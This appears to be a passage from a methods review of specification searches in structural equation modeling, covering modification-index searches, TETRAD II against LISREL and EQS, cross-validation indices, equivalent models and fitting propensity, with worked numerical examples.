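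Searching more deeply also found more of the target changes. With 500 observations and the small family, the first eight changes in a sample included 94% of the population's first four, while the first four included 82%. Picking eight of the 69 parameters at random would have found about 12%. However, at least half of the eight changes fall outside the target set. Some of these extra suggestions may be real, since the fit in the population was still imperfect after twelve additions, so the researcher has to decide which are worth testing.

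Green and Thompson conclude that a search can generate hypotheses if the sample is moderately large (500 was enough here) and the family is small, but that it seldom supports strong conclusions. That seems right for this model, though their conditions were easier than those in real research. The simulated data were perfectly normal, and they replaced any sample that caused estimation problems. They also warn that other models would require different sample sizes. MacCallum took a similar position in 1995, accepting exploratory searches as long as researchers disclose them and evaluate the result on new data.

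### Errors that more data does not cure

All the percentages from the hospital data measure agreement with a search on the full data set or its covariance matrix. The true structure is unknown, and that search could have got it wrong.

Capitalization on chance means choosing changes that fit the accidents of one sample. These accidents differ between samples, so searches that fit them produce different models, though the differences shrink as samples grow. A misspecification error, such as the false covariance between the errors of M and Y in the three-variable example, is a wrong change that looks right because other parts of the model are wrong. Large samples all lead to the same mistake, so a search result can replicate perfectly even when it is wrong.

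For example, the model Fan used for simulations has three factors, each measured by three questionnaire items. The first factor affects the second, and the second affects the third, both with a coefficient of 0.6. Item 4 mainly measures the second factor but also has a small loading of 0.3 on the first. Suppose a researcher does not know about this loading and leaves it out.

In the population, item 4 correlates at 0.441 with each of the first factor's three items. A model without the small loading can fit item 4's correlations with all the other items, but it then implies a correlation of only 0.347 with these three, which is 0.094 too low. A researcher can remove this difference by freeing the covariances between the error of item 4 and the errors of items 1, 2 and 3, and estimating each at 0.094. The respecified model reproduces the population covariance matrix exactly, although all three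 added covariances are zero in the true model.

In a sample of 200, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could easily hide the discrepancy or produce a similar one elsewhere. In a sample of 2,000, the standard error is below 0.02 but the discrepancy is still 0.094, so collecting more data would make the researcher more confident in the three false covariances.

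A search that could also free the missing loading would have a good chance of finding it, because that single change removes all three discrepancies. But a search that can free only error covariances, the parameters researchers free most readily, cannot reach the true model. Restricting a search therefore helps only if the allowed changes include the correct ones.

The harm from such errors depends on what the model is for. In this example, the estimated path from the first factor to the second is still 0.6 after all three false covariances are added, so a researcher interested only in that path would lose little. Fan and Hancock found in 2006 that adding needless parameters to a correct measurement model usually had a negligible effect on the relationships between factors. Fan later ran simulations that started from incorrect models, with 1,400 samples for each condition, and warned about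 adding error covariances when the initial model has missing paths.

The two kinds of error also interact. An early change that fits a chance pattern in the sample leaves the model misspecified for every later step, which can make other wrong changes look right. Green and Thompson therefore expect large samples to reduce misspecification errors indirectly, though no sample is large enough to eliminate them.

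### TETRAD II against LISREL and EQS

A search that adds one parameter at a time examines a tiny fraction of the possible models. For 12 variables there are about 5 × 10²⁶ causal graphs without cycles, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Aid in the Development of Causal Models*, a 1990 report to the US Navy by Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues. Their program TETRAD II could examine more of these graphs because it did not have to estimate coefficients.

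The program relies on relationships between correlations that a graph implies whatever the strength of its arrows. Suppose one factor causes four measures, A, B, C and D, with standardized loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings, so

r(AB) × r(CD) = r(AC) × r(BD) = r(AD) × r(BC) = 0.168.

The differences between these products, called tetrad differences, are all zero whatever the loadings. If the errors of A and B also have a covariance of 0.1, r(AB) rises from 0.56 to 0.66 and the first product becomes 0.198, while the other two remain equal. This pattern shows that something connects either A with B or C with D, since a covariance between the errors of C and D would produce the same pattern.

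TETRAD II raises a graph's score for each zero difference that the graph implies and the data support, and lowers it for each one that the data contradict. Among graphs with equal scores, it ranks those with fewer arrows higher. Adding an arrow never makes a graph imply more zero differences, so the program can calculate the highest score any extension of a graph could reach and skip all the extensions if that score is too low. It returns every graph tied for first place.

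Spirtes, Scheines and Glymour (1990), in *Simulation Studies of the Reliability of Computer-Aided Model Specification*, compared this program with the automatic searches in LISREL VI and EQS, two widely used SEM packages. They chose nine true models with one to three latent variables and five or eight measured ones, and gave most of the coefficients random values. For each model they generated 20 samples of 200 and 20 samples of 2,000, making 360 data sets in all. They removed some of the relationships from each true model and had all three programs try to restore them. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a later book by the same three researchers, reports these success rates:

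| Search | N = 200 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TETRAD II, true model anywhere on its list | 52.2% | 95% |
| TETRAD II, one model picked at random from the list | 30.2% | 42.3% |
| LISREL VI | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| EQS | 10.0% | 13.3% |

The comparison of 95% with 18.8% is unfair because LISREL gave only one model, while TETRAD II listed about four on average in the large samples, and about eleven for one of the nine true models. A better comparison uses the chance that a model picked at random from TETRAD II's list is correct, which is 42.3%, still more than twice LISREL's rate.

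The larger samples barely helped LISREL and EQS, so sampling error cannot have been their main problem. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* gives three reasons for their failures. Both programs had to estimate the coefficients of an initial model that was wrong, and the estimation sometimes failed or gave very inaccurate values. When several parameters tied for the largest modification index, both programs chose one arbitrarily and never tried the others. They were also worse than TETRAD II at deciding when to stop. Ties mattered most for the first of the nine models, where following up every tied parameter would have raised LISREL's successes in the large samples from 3 out of 20 to 16.

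Jöreskog and Sörbom, who created LISREL, and Bentler, who created EQS, replied in the same journal issue. Bentler and Chou (1990), *Model Search With TETRAD II and EQS*, objected that nobody recommends or uses the blind forward search that the contest tested. Researchers were certainly advised to use theory as well. However, Cribbie cites reviews of 37 published studies that acknowledged modifying a model, and only one of those studies rejected a change because it made no theoretical sense. Researchers may reject changes without reporting it, but that figure does not suggest that theory restrained many searches.

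Jöreskog and Sörbom (1990), in *Model Search With TETRAD II and LISREL*, objected to the scoring. Some models are equivalent, meaning that no data of the kind considered can distinguish them, so a program that returns an equivalent of the true model has done as well as the data allow. When they repeated the test on the eighth model and counted every model equivalent to the true one as correct, they found that LISREL performed very well.

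The objection is sound, but equivalent models explain only some of LISREL's low score, and poor searching explains much of the rest. The objection was tested on the eighth model, where it was likely to help LISREL most because TETRAD II returned about eleven candidates. For the fourth model, TETRAD II returned only one, which suggests that the search space held no equivalent for LISREL to find, yet LISREL still missed the right answer in 9 of the 20 large samples. For the fifth model, LISREL failed in all 20, partly because its calculations broke down, while TETRAD II succeeded every time.

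The contest had other limits too. TETRAD II's developers designed it and chose the program's settings. They used different settings for the two sample sizes and did not know whether either choice was the best. Every starting model was a correct model with pieces missing, which is seldom true in real research, so no program ever had to remove a false arrow.

In samples of 200, TETRAD II's list contained the true model 52.2% of the time overall, but 75.7% of the time when LISREL's answer was also on the list. In samples of 2,000, LISREL was right 61.8% of the time when the two programs agreed and never when they disagreed. Agreement between searches that work in different ways is therefore some evidence that a result is correct, though in these tests the programs were often wrong even when they agreed.

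### Later search methods

Some later methods keep the usual measures of fit but search more widely. Marcoulides, Drezner and Schumacker introduced Tabu search to SEM in 1998. It looks for combinations of parameters that fit well together, rather than depending on a single sequence of additions, but it can still select a false combination that fits. SEM forests, which Brandmaier and colleagues proposed in 2016, instead look for groups that need different parameter values. They repeatedly split resampled data by characteristics such as age or sex and leave the researcher's graph unchanged.

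Scheines, Spirtes and colleagues argue in *The TETRAD Project* that model searches should meet the standards statisticians apply to coefficient estimates. A search should become accurate as the sample grows, and it should show when the data cannot settle the answer. Their PC algorithm starts from the correlations and any background knowledge instead of repairing an initial model, and it returns a class of equivalent graphs with the features they share. Its guarantees depend on assumptions, including that there is no feedback and that independence in the data reflects missing arrows rather than effects that happen to cancel out.

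Under favourable conditions, such methods can be very accurate. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* describes a test with 32 measured variables, eight for each of four latent variables. Other influences contaminated 11 of the measured variables. The researchers specified which measured variables belonged to which latent variable, and the program then inferred which latent variables were unrelated, or related only through another. They ran it on 20 samples at each of three sizes. It made no mistakes in 65% of the samples of size 100, 95% of those of size 500 and all of those of size 2,000.

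Real data were harder. Spirtes and colleagues, in their report to the Navy, tried an early path-building method on a survey of what makes academic psychologists productive. Rogers and Maranto had already built a model of the same data by combining six theories and deleting the paths that were not significant. Without using any theory, the method found eight of their eleven connections and missed the three weakest. It did much worse at orienting the arrows, and returned a long list of possible orientations that did not include the published one. Wrongly judging two variables to be independent removes only one connection, but the method also uses that judgement to orient arrows, and each arrow helps to determine the direction of others.

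The same report describes an attempt to find the causes of success and satisfaction among Navy recruiters. The method had worked on simulated data with four latent variables. Given 15 latent variables from the recruiter survey, it found no causal connections among them. Smaller subsets gave more reasonable results, but whether the program connected two variables depended partly on which others were in the analysis. Spirtes and colleagues attributed these problems mostly to the data, which were far from the normal distribution that their tests of independence assumed.

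## Cross-validation of a respecified model

A respecified model may fit well only because the search adapted it to one sample, so the natural check is to test it on another. Statisticians first used this check, called cross-validation, in regression. Cudeck and Browne (1983) extended it to structural equation models in *Cross-Validation of Covariance Structures*. They wanted researchers to rely less on developing a model in a single sample and to look for "models which will perform optimally in future samples".

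### Calibration and validation samples

The procedure needs two independent samples from the same population, or one sample that the researcher splits at random. The researcher fits each candidate model to the calibration sample in the usual way, which gives a model-implied covariance matrix Σ̂c. The estimates then stay fixed. The researcher computes the covariance matrix Sv of the validation sample and measures how far the two matrices are apart:

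CVI = log|Σ̂c| + tr(Sv Σ̂c⁻¹) − log|Sv| − p

This cross-validation index uses the same discrepancy measure as ordinary fitting, but the software does not adjust any parameters to reduce it. The researcher chooses the model with the lowest index.

In the earlier example, X and M correlate at 0.5, M and Y at 0.5, and X and Y at 0.40. The candidates are the chain X → M → Y and a larger graph that adds a direct arrow from X to Y. In the calibration sample, the chain has a discrepancy of 0.041 and the larger graph has none. The validation sample might have the same correlations between X and M and between M and Y, but a lower one between X and Y.

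| Correlation of X and Y in the validation sample | CVI of the chain | CVI with the direct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.019 |

The direct arrow improves prediction if the new correlation is above about 0.327 and worsens it otherwise. The larger graph has no degrees of freedom, so chi-square could never count against it, but cross-validation can because the coefficients are fixed.

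The index has no absolute standard. Boomsma (1996) explains in *De adequaatheid van covariantiestructuurmodellen* that, for p variables, sampling error in the validation sample raises the index's average by p(p+1)/2 divided by one less than the sample size. With three variables and 200 observations, this is 0.03. The increase is the same for every model of the same variables, so it does not affect their ranking.

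In double cross-validation, the researcher then swaps the two samples and repeats the procedure, so that each model has two indices. If the better index belongs to a different model in each direction, the data are probably too noisy for the researcher to choose between them. The dissertation *The performance of cross-validation indices used to select among competing covariance structure models* compared the methods over 1,000 simulated replications and found that double indices outperformed simple ones in some conditions. All the indices tended to do better with larger samples and stronger factor loadings, and worse when the data were less normally distributed.

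### Estimating the index from one sample

Splitting a sample leaves half as much data for estimating the coefficients. *Single Sample Cross-Validation Indices for Covariance Structures* (Browne and Cudeck, 1989) therefore uses the full sample to estimate the average value the cross-validation index would have with a second sample of the same size.

The derivation depends on a distinction that Browne and Cudeck (1992), in *Alternative Ways of Assessing Model Fit*, draw between two kinds of error. The error of approximation, F₀, is the misfit that remains when the graph has its best possible coefficients for the whole population. The overall error also includes the cost of estimating those coefficients from a sample, which is about t/n for t free parameters and n = N − 1. Writing k for p(p+1)/2, Boomsma gives these approximate averages:

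discrepancy in the sample used for fitting ≈ F₀ + k/n − t/n
discrepancy in a new sample ≈ F₀ + k/n + t/n

Fitting therefore makes a model look better by t/n in its own sample and makes it predict worse by t/n in a new one. Adding the difference to the observed discrepancy F gives the expected cross-validation index:

ECVI = F + 2t/n

With maximum-likelihood estimation, this is the Akaike information criterion (AIC) divided by n. AIC is chi-square plus twice the number of free parameters, so the two measures always rank models in the same order. (The R package lavaan divides by N instead of n, which makes little difference.)

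In the three-variable example, the chain has five free parameters and the larger graph has six. With the same correlations at two sample sizes, the results are:

| Sample size | ECVI of the chain | ECVI with the direct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.386 | 0.414 |
| 200 | 0.091 | 0.060 |

The ranking reverses because the penalty for the sixth parameter shrinks as the sample grows. *Cross-Validation Methods* (2000) points out that the best number of parameters also depends on sample size for two-sample indices. In a small enough sample, leaving out a weak but real effect gives better predictions than estimating it badly.

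An extra parameter lowers the ECVI whenever it reduces chi-square by more than 2. This rule is lenient. A useless parameter chosen in advance passes it in about 16% of large samples, compared with 5% for the usual threshold of 3.84.

### Whether a second sample is worth its cost

Oud, Haughton and Jansen (1996), in *Information and Other Criteria in Structural Equation Model Selection*, tested how often these measures select the right model. They simulated six variables that measured three factors, with 500 samples at each sample size, and fitted five models ranging from too simple to too complex. The simpler models wrongly constrained some error variances to be equal. The true variances were 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 in the easy case and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 in the hard case.

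The comparison included the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For each free parameter, BIC adds the natural logarithm of N to chi-square, while AIC adds 2. The table shows the share of samples in which each measure picked the correct model.

| Case | Measure | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 1,000 | N = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | ECVI or AIC | 86% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| | Two-sample CVI | 72% | 57% | 68% | 73% |
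| | BIC | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard | ECVI or AIC | 11% | 33% | 49% | 84% |
| | Two-sample CVI | 21% | 27% | 46% | 71% |
| | BIC | 2% | 3% | 13% | 89% |

The two-sample CVI did worse than the ECVI in most conditions, even though it used twice as much data, since each validation sample was as large as the calibration sample. In the easy case with 1,000 observations, it picked a model that was too complex 32% of the time, compared with 13% for the ECVI. This happens because a single useless arrow lowers the CVI whenever its estimates in the two samples have the same sign and the validation estimate is more than half the size of the calibration estimate. In large samples of equal size, those conditions are met about 35% of the time.

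A second sample is still useful when the model comes from a search. Oud and colleagues wrote down all five models before generating any samples, and the ECVI penalty assumes that the researcher did so. A forward search instead adds the best of many candidates. If all 69 parameters in the small family for the hospital data were zero and their modification indices were independent, the largest index would have a median of about 6.6. It would almost always exceed 2, so a researcher using the ECVI would almost always add a useless parameter. With BIC, the researcher would add one about 77% of the time in a sample of 200. A validation sample plays no part in the search, so a comparison on it needs no correction for the number of candidates the researcher tried in the calibration sample.

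Splitting one sample gives this protection but can make the right structure harder to find. Zhou (2022), in *Evaluation of the Split-Data Strategy in Factor Analysis*, simulated researchers who explore which factors affect which questionnaire items and then test the resulting model. In every condition, exploring one half of the data and testing on the other found the right structure less often than using the whole sample for both steps. Zhou considers splitting acceptable only with more than 1,000 observations and a clear factor structure. The simulations compared only how often each strategy found the right structure, though, and using the whole sample twice still makes the final test too favourable. When researchers can collect a new sample, it is better to search the full original sample and test the model on the new one.

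### What to hold fixed in the new sample

Cudeck and Browne's index tests the graph and its coefficients together, which can be too strict. Suppose X and M correlate at 0.3 in the new sample, M and Y at 0.6, and X and Y at 0.18. The chain fits this sample perfectly with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.6, since 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. But with both coefficients fixed at the calibration value of 0.5, the chain's CVI is 0.099, more than twice the misfit that the missing arrow caused in the original data.

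A researcher who cares only about the structure can keep the graph and re-estimate its coefficients in the new sample. The chain then has a chi-square of zero in that sample. The p-value can be interpreted in the usual way again, because the researcher chose the graph before seeing these data.

One weakness of re-estimating is that parameters added in the search can adapt to the new sample too. The graph with the direct arrow would fit any three correlations perfectly, so its overall fit is uninformative. The useful test is whether the added arrow is again significant with the same sign. This is one planned test, so the threshold of 3.84 is appropriate.

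Repeating the whole search in the new sample tests the procedure for choosing modifications, as the earlier comparisons across samples of hospital employees did. A respecified model can fit well when re-estimated even if a fresh search would produce a different graph that fits equally well. In that case the first graph may still be right, but the researcher has less reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

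### Reusing the validation sample

Suppose the respecified model does badly on the validation sample, so the researcher goes back to the list of modification indices, frees a different parameter and tries again. If the researcher tests 20 useless parameters this way, and the tests are independent and each at the 0.05 level, there is a 64% chance that at least one is significant. By then the researcher has used the validation sample to choose the model, so it has become a second calibration sample.

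Choosing the lowest CVI from a long list creates the same problem. If 20 models were equally good and the errors in their indices were independent and normal, the lowest index would be about 1.9 standard errors too low on average. Similar models tested on the same sample have correlated errors, which makes the bias smaller but harder to calculate.

In the course notes *Specification Search*, Hess tells students to run every search on the calibration sample alone. Comparing three or four models on the validation sample, as Cudeck and Browne intended, introduces much less bias than running a long search on it, but an unbiased estimate of the selected model's fit still requires a third sample.

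### The case for rival models stated in advance

MacCallum and colleagues cross-validated modified models in their 1992 study and found that the results could "behave erratically" over repeated samples. Even in the simple three-variable example, if the true effect of X on Y is 0.20 and a researcher splits 200 observations into halves, the correct graph has the lower CVI only about 79% of the time. A specification search usually adds several parameters, many of them weaker than 0.20, and the comparison can go wrong on each one.

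They recommended stating rival models in advance because of this erratic behaviour and because the modifications themselves differed so much between samples. A search that makes four additions from a family of 178 parameters has about 40 million possible outcomes, far more than the three graphs a researcher might write down beforehand. Comparing so few candidates leaves much less room to capitalize on chance, and the researcher can use the whole sample to do it. Each graph also has a theory behind it, so its arrows have some support apart from their fit.

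*Model Specification and Model Identification* classifies a comparison of several models as confirmatory if the researcher formulates the models and hypotheses before looking at the data. For example, a researcher who suspects that X affects Y both directly and through M can decide beforehand to fit the graph with and without the direct arrow.

The recommendation depends on having good rival models. One model will always come out best, even if all of them are badly wrong, so the researcher still has to check how well the best one fits. If it fits poorly, the researcher may have to start a specification search after all.

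### Rankings that change from sample to sample

Even a short list of models fixed in advance does not guarantee a stable choice. In *The Problem of Model Selection Uncertainty in Structural Equation Modeling*, Preacher and Merkle (2012) generated data on nine variables from one path model. They drew 1,000 samples at each of six sample sizes and ranked three incorrect models by BIC in every sample.

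Model A was selected about 95% of the time in samples of size 80 to 200. In samples of 500, it was selected 72% of the time and B 24%. The margins could be misleading too. By a common convention, a BIC difference of more than 6 counts as strong evidence. At N = 500, 58% of the samples gave strong evidence for A over its nearest rival, while 14% gave strong evidence for B. A researcher with one sample cannot tell which group it belongs to.

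Preacher and Merkle conclude that this uncertainty does not necessarily shrink as samples grow. This holds over much of the range of sample sizes they studied, because B has more parameters than A and ranks above it only when the sample is large enough to outweigh the penalty for them. Near that sample size, either model can rank first. By N = 5,000, however, B ranked first by a strong margin in 95% of samples, and most of the remaining uncertainty was about which model ranked second. In another set of models that differed more in fit, the ranking was already fairly stable in samples of 80.

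Preacher and Merkle also tried to measure the uncertainty from a single sample by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples of the same size from the original one, with replacement. The resulting rankings depended too heavily on the original sample. Splitting the sample may not work either, because sample size affects which model BIC favours. On average, BIC is 21 points lower for B than for A at N = 1,500. Their formula implies that in half-samples of 750, the average BIC would be about 4 points lower for A. They conclude that "there really is no substitute for replication". They tested only BIC but expect similar criteria to behave in much the same way.

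### Good predictions from wrong arrows

A low CVI in a held-out sample is good evidence that a model predicts these variables' covariances in the population both samples came from. If the samples are random halves of one data set, they also share a questionnaire, setting and year, much as held-out prompts share wording with the original prompts when both come from the same templates. A sample from another hospital or decade would be a harder test.

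A model can predict covariances well even if its arrows are wrong. In the three-variable example, a researcher could have freed a covariance between the errors of M and Y instead of adding the direct arrow. Both graphs reproduce the calibration matrix exactly, so they have the same CVI in every validation sample, and no holdout of this kind can distinguish them.

A false model can also pass cross-validation when the data could in principle favour the true one. In Fan's example, the model with three false error covariances in place of a missing loading would keep predicting well in validation samples of any size. The true model has two fewer parameters to estimate, which would give it a slight advantage of about 0.01 on the index in samples of 200, but the researcher would see this advantage only by including the true model in the comparison.

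Wrong arrows matter when someone acts on the model. In the three-variable example, the false covariance doubles the estimated effect of M on Y, and a researcher would have to intervene on M to discover the error.

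## Equivalent models and models that fit almost any data

New data of the same kind could not distinguish the false error covariance from the direct arrow because the two graphs are equivalent models. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, call two models equivalent if they imply the same covariance matrix when fitted to the same data. Chi-square and every other measure of overall fit are then identical. A specification search that arrives at one of several equivalent models gives no statistical reason to prefer it to the others.

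### One correlation from three graphs

The simplest case is the one in Newsom's handout, where a chain, its reverse and a fork all fitted the same three correlations. To see why, standardize the variables and let a be the correlation of X with M, and b the correlation of M with Y. In the chain X → M → Y, the equation for Y is Y = bM + e, where e is unrelated to X. Therefore

cov(X, Y) = b × cov(X, M) + cov(X, e) = ab.

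In the reversed chain X ← M ← Y, the equation for X is X = aM + e, where e is unrelated to Y, so the covariance of X and Y is a × cov(M, Y), which is again ab. In the fork X ← M → Y, the equations for X and Y both contain M and their errors are unrelated, so the covariance is ab times the variance of M, which is 1. None of the graphs restricts a or b, so all three can produce the same correlation matrices, those in which the correlation of X and Y is the product of the other two correlations. For example, if X and M have a correlation of 0.5, and so do M and Y, then the correlation of X and Y is 0.25.

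Unlike the other three graphs, X → M ← Y implies that X and Y are uncorrelated, because they share an effect but no cause. A correlation of 0.25 between X and Y in a large sample would rule this graph out, but the other three would still fit equally well.

An intervention on M separates them. Suppose a researcher overrides whatever normally determines M and raises it by one standard deviation:

| Graph | Implied correlation of X and Y | Change in X | Change in Y |
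|---|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X ← M ← Y | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X ← M → Y | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X → M ← Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Activation patching gives interpretability researchers an experiment of this kind, although several different circuits in one network can still pass the same tests.

Without an experiment, some researchers try to determine an arrow's direction by reversing it and comparing the coefficients. Cintron and Thoemmes report that journal reviewers still ask for this check, and they give an example in which it fails. In the true model, X affects M by 0.10, M affects Y by 0.40, and X affects Y directly by 0.70. The indirect effect of X on Y through M is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. Reversing the arrow between M and Y gives a false model that fits just as well. In that model, X affects Y by 0.74 and Y affects M by about 0.88, so the indirect effect is 0.65. In a sample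 of 200 with these correlations, the indirect effect would be significant in the false model but not in the true one, so a researcher using the check would choose the wrong direction.

### Rules for finding equivalents

In 1986 Stelzl published rules for finding the equivalents of a path model, and in 1990 Lee and Hershberger offered a simpler replacement rule. In a graph without feedback or error covariances, a researcher can replace an arrow from A to B with a covariance between the errors of A and B if every cause of A is also a cause of B. If A and B have exactly the same other causes, the researcher can also reverse the arrow. Neither change affects the fit.

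The replacement works because A is the sum of its causes' effects and an error, and the arrow passes both on to B. The same causes already have arrows to B, so the coefficients of those arrows can change to make up for the lost effects, and the new covariance makes up for the lost error.

In X → M → Y, nothing causes X and only X directly causes M, so the researcher can reverse the first arrow to get the fork X ← M → Y. Now nothing causes M, so the researcher can also reverse the second arrow to get X ← M ← Y. Reversing the second arrow first would break the rule, because X directly causes M but not Y, and would produce X → M ← Y, which does not fit the same data.

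Directed acyclic graphs have only single-headed arrows and no feedback. Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two such graphs imply the same independence relations if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction. A collider is a variable where two arrows meet, and it is unshielded if the variables at the other ends of those arrows are not adjacent. The first three graphs in the table have the same adjacencies and no colliders, while in the fourth M is an unshielded collider. The full set of graphs that imply the same independence relations is called a Markov equivalence class. With linear equations and normal errors, graphs in the same class are also equivalent as structural equation models.

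By the theorem, a chain of six variables has six graphs in its equivalence class, because any of the six variables can be the one from which all the arrows lead away. If arrows join every pair of the six variables, no collider is unshielded, so all 720 possible causal orders are equivalent.

The replacement rule can generate equivalent models, but two models may be equivalent even if the rule fails to turn one into the other. *On structural equation model equivalence* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for equivalence, which can also show when two models are not equivalent. The condition also covers models with restricted parameters, and the earlier rules follow from it.

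### Equivalents of published models

*Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology* (Breckler, 1990) reviewed 72 articles published in four personality and social psychology journals between 1977 and 1987. Only one mentioned a specific equivalent model, although 29 used phrases implying they had established causal relations.

One of the articles, by Bagozzi and Burnkrant, treated people's feelings and beliefs about something as correlated causes of their behaviour. Breckler counts at least 26 equivalent models. Each of the three pairs of variables can be linked by an arrow in either direction or by a covariance, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 graphs, including the published one and two feedback loops. One equivalent model reverses both arrows, so that behaviour shapes feelings and beliefs, as self-perception theory holds. Another has no arrows and treats all three variables as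 correlated components of an attitude.

Breckler suggests preferring these two alternatives because all their relationships are statistically significant, while the published path from beliefs to behaviour is not. But the example of the reversed arrow shows why significance is a poor guide to direction. Breckler's better argument is that the version without arrows suits data collected at a single time.

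Models that are not strictly equivalent can also be hard to separate in practice. In the published model from a study of class attendance with 236 participants, attitudes affected intentions, and intentions directly affected attendance. When Breckler swapped attitudes and intentions, chi-square rose only from 55.6 to 56.3, with 36 degrees of freedom in both models. If each model's chi-square grew in proportion to the sample size, the study would need about 2,000 participants before the difference in BIC passed the usual threshold of six.

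In 1993, MacCallum, Wegener, Uchino and Fabrigar examined 53 published applications and found that equivalent models existed routinely, often in large numbers, and that researchers almost always ignored them. *The Presence of Equivalent Models in Strategic Management Research* (2006) examined 109 studies and concluded that equivalent models were a cause for concern in most of them.

Many equivalent models are absurd, such as a graph in which exam results cause the parents' schooling, so large counts can exaggerate the problem. But one plausible equivalent model is enough to undermine a causal conclusion. When MacCallum and colleagues studied three of their 53 applications in detail, they found equivalent models that offered meaningful alternative explanations.

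### Fitting propensity

Even when two models are not equivalent, one may fit better simply because it can fit more kinds of data. *Quantifying Parsimony in Structural Equation Modeling* (Preacher, 2006) defines a model's fitting propensity as its average ability to fit diverse data patterns. Criteria such as AIC and BIC adjust for flexibility by counting free parameters, but models with the same number of free parameters can differ widely in what data they can fit.

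Preacher demonstrated this by fitting two path models, each with five free parameters, to 10,000 random correlation matrices for three variables. The root mean squared residual, a measure of the typical gap between observed and implied correlations, averaged 0.246 for one model and 0.082 for the other. Falk and Muthukrishna's *Parsimony in Model Selection* (2020) identifies the first as a collider, like X → M ← Y, and the second as a chain. In their replication, the median residuals were 0.229 and 0.105.

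The chain fits more data because its one restriction is easier to satisfy. It requires the correlation of X and Y to be near the product of the other two correlations, and that product can take any value. The collider requires that correlation to be near zero. Among all possible sets of three positive correlations, about 22% meet the chain's requirement to within 0.1, and about 10% meet the collider's. The chain, its reverse and the fork have the same fitting propensity because they are equivalent models, which fit exactly the same data.

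In a second test, Preacher compared two models of six variables with 11 free parameters each. In the first, each variable affects the next in a series, as in repeated measurements of one person, so correlations weaken with distance along the series. In the second, one factor causes all six. The series model fitted 27 of 10,000 random matrices acceptably and the factor model fitted 136, with only four in common.

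A model with more parameters can be less flexible than one with fewer. A two-factor model with 12 free parameters fitted random data worse than another with nine, because the larger model fixed the correlation between its factors at zero. This implied zero correlations between all nine pairs of measures from different factors. Preacher's earlier dissertation, *The Role of Model Complexity in the Evaluation of Structural Equation Models* (2003), found that limits on parameter values also affect the range of data a model can fit.

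These differences could affect real choices between models. In 2002, Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff compared several factor models of well-being and preferred the one that fitted best. Preacher fitted five of their models to random matrices. The ranking was the same as in the real data, except that two neighbouring models, practically tied on the random matrices, swapped places. The preferred model may still be right, but one could have predicted its top rank without any data on well-being.

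### The dispute over bifactor models

A prominent example is the p-factor theory, which holds that one general factor underlies all mental disorders. Researchers usually test it with a bifactor model, in which a general factor affects every symptom and several specific factors each affect a group of symptoms. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues argue that the model's good fit in hundreds of studies is weak support for the theory because the model can fit so many data patterns, including implausible ones. Researchers have treated the repeated good fit as successful replication even though the loadings differed markedly between studies.

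Bonifay and colleagues compared three bifactor models of 16 variables, each with 48 free parameters. They counted how many of 10,000 random matrices each model fitted within a set threshold.

| Specific factors | Pairs of variables that share a specific factor | Matrices within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 of 120 | 41.7% |
| 4 | 24 of 120 | 35.0% |
| 5 | 18 of 120 | 29.6% |

With fewer specific factors, each affects more variables and can help explain more of the correlations that the general factor does not. A researcher who chooses the number of specific factors by fit may therefore favour three for reasons unrelated to the data.

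The percentages are not rates of good fit. The threshold was 4 on lavaan's fit function, which is half of F, so in a sample of 1,000 a model with a chi-square of nearly 8,000 on 88 degrees of freedom could pass. Any researcher would reject such a model. The ranking is more secure because it was the same at every threshold.

*Assessing the fitting propensity of factor models* (2025), by Bader and Moshagen, reached a different conclusion, based on three million random matrices. They found that the number of free parameters explained most of the differences in flexibility between commonly used factor models, and that bifactor models were no more flexible than their number of parameters implied. If so, ordinary fit indices that adjust for the number of parameters would allow a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues object that the models compared had different numbers of parameters, so the study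 could not isolate the effect of a model's form.

The objection is right about what the study could isolate, but the two sets of results are partly compatible. Parameter counts may explain most of the differences in the comparisons researchers usually make, while form can still matter when the counts are equal. Its effect is sometimes small even then, since Bonifay and colleagues also compared two other models with 42 parameters each and found that they fitted nearly equal shares of the random matrices.

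### How much evidence a good fit provides

A good fit supports a theory to the extent that the model would have fitted badly if the theory were false. Suppose a model would almost certainly fit if its theory were true. A good fit then multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by at most 2.5 if the model would also fit 40% of the data sets that could arise if the theory were false, and by at most 100 if it would fit only 1% of them. Fitting the model to random matrices gives only a rough idea of these percentages, because the data that rival theories predict are not random.

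A specification search adds flexibility of its own, so the relevant propensity belongs to the whole search family, not to the final model alone. (The same concern applies to alignment maps flexible enough to match almost any algorithm to a network.)

### Choosing between models that fit equally well

Breckler recommends that authors try to identify the models equivalent to their own and discuss whether each is plausible, and that editors and reviewers watch for any they missed. Cintron and Thoemmes provide an online tool that helps with this for three-variable models and shows how different causal assumptions shrink the list. Listing the equivalent models shows which conclusions depend on assumptions that the data cannot test, though it does not identify the right model.

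Time order can rule out some equivalent models. If X happened before M and Y, it cannot be their effect, which leaves only the first chain among the three equivalent graphs. The order in which researchers took the measurements is weaker evidence. Breckler discusses a study that measured men's attitudes to violence several days before measuring their aggression in a laboratory. Those attitudes might reflect earlier aggression, and the data might have supported a model with the arrows reversed if the researchers had measured aggression first.

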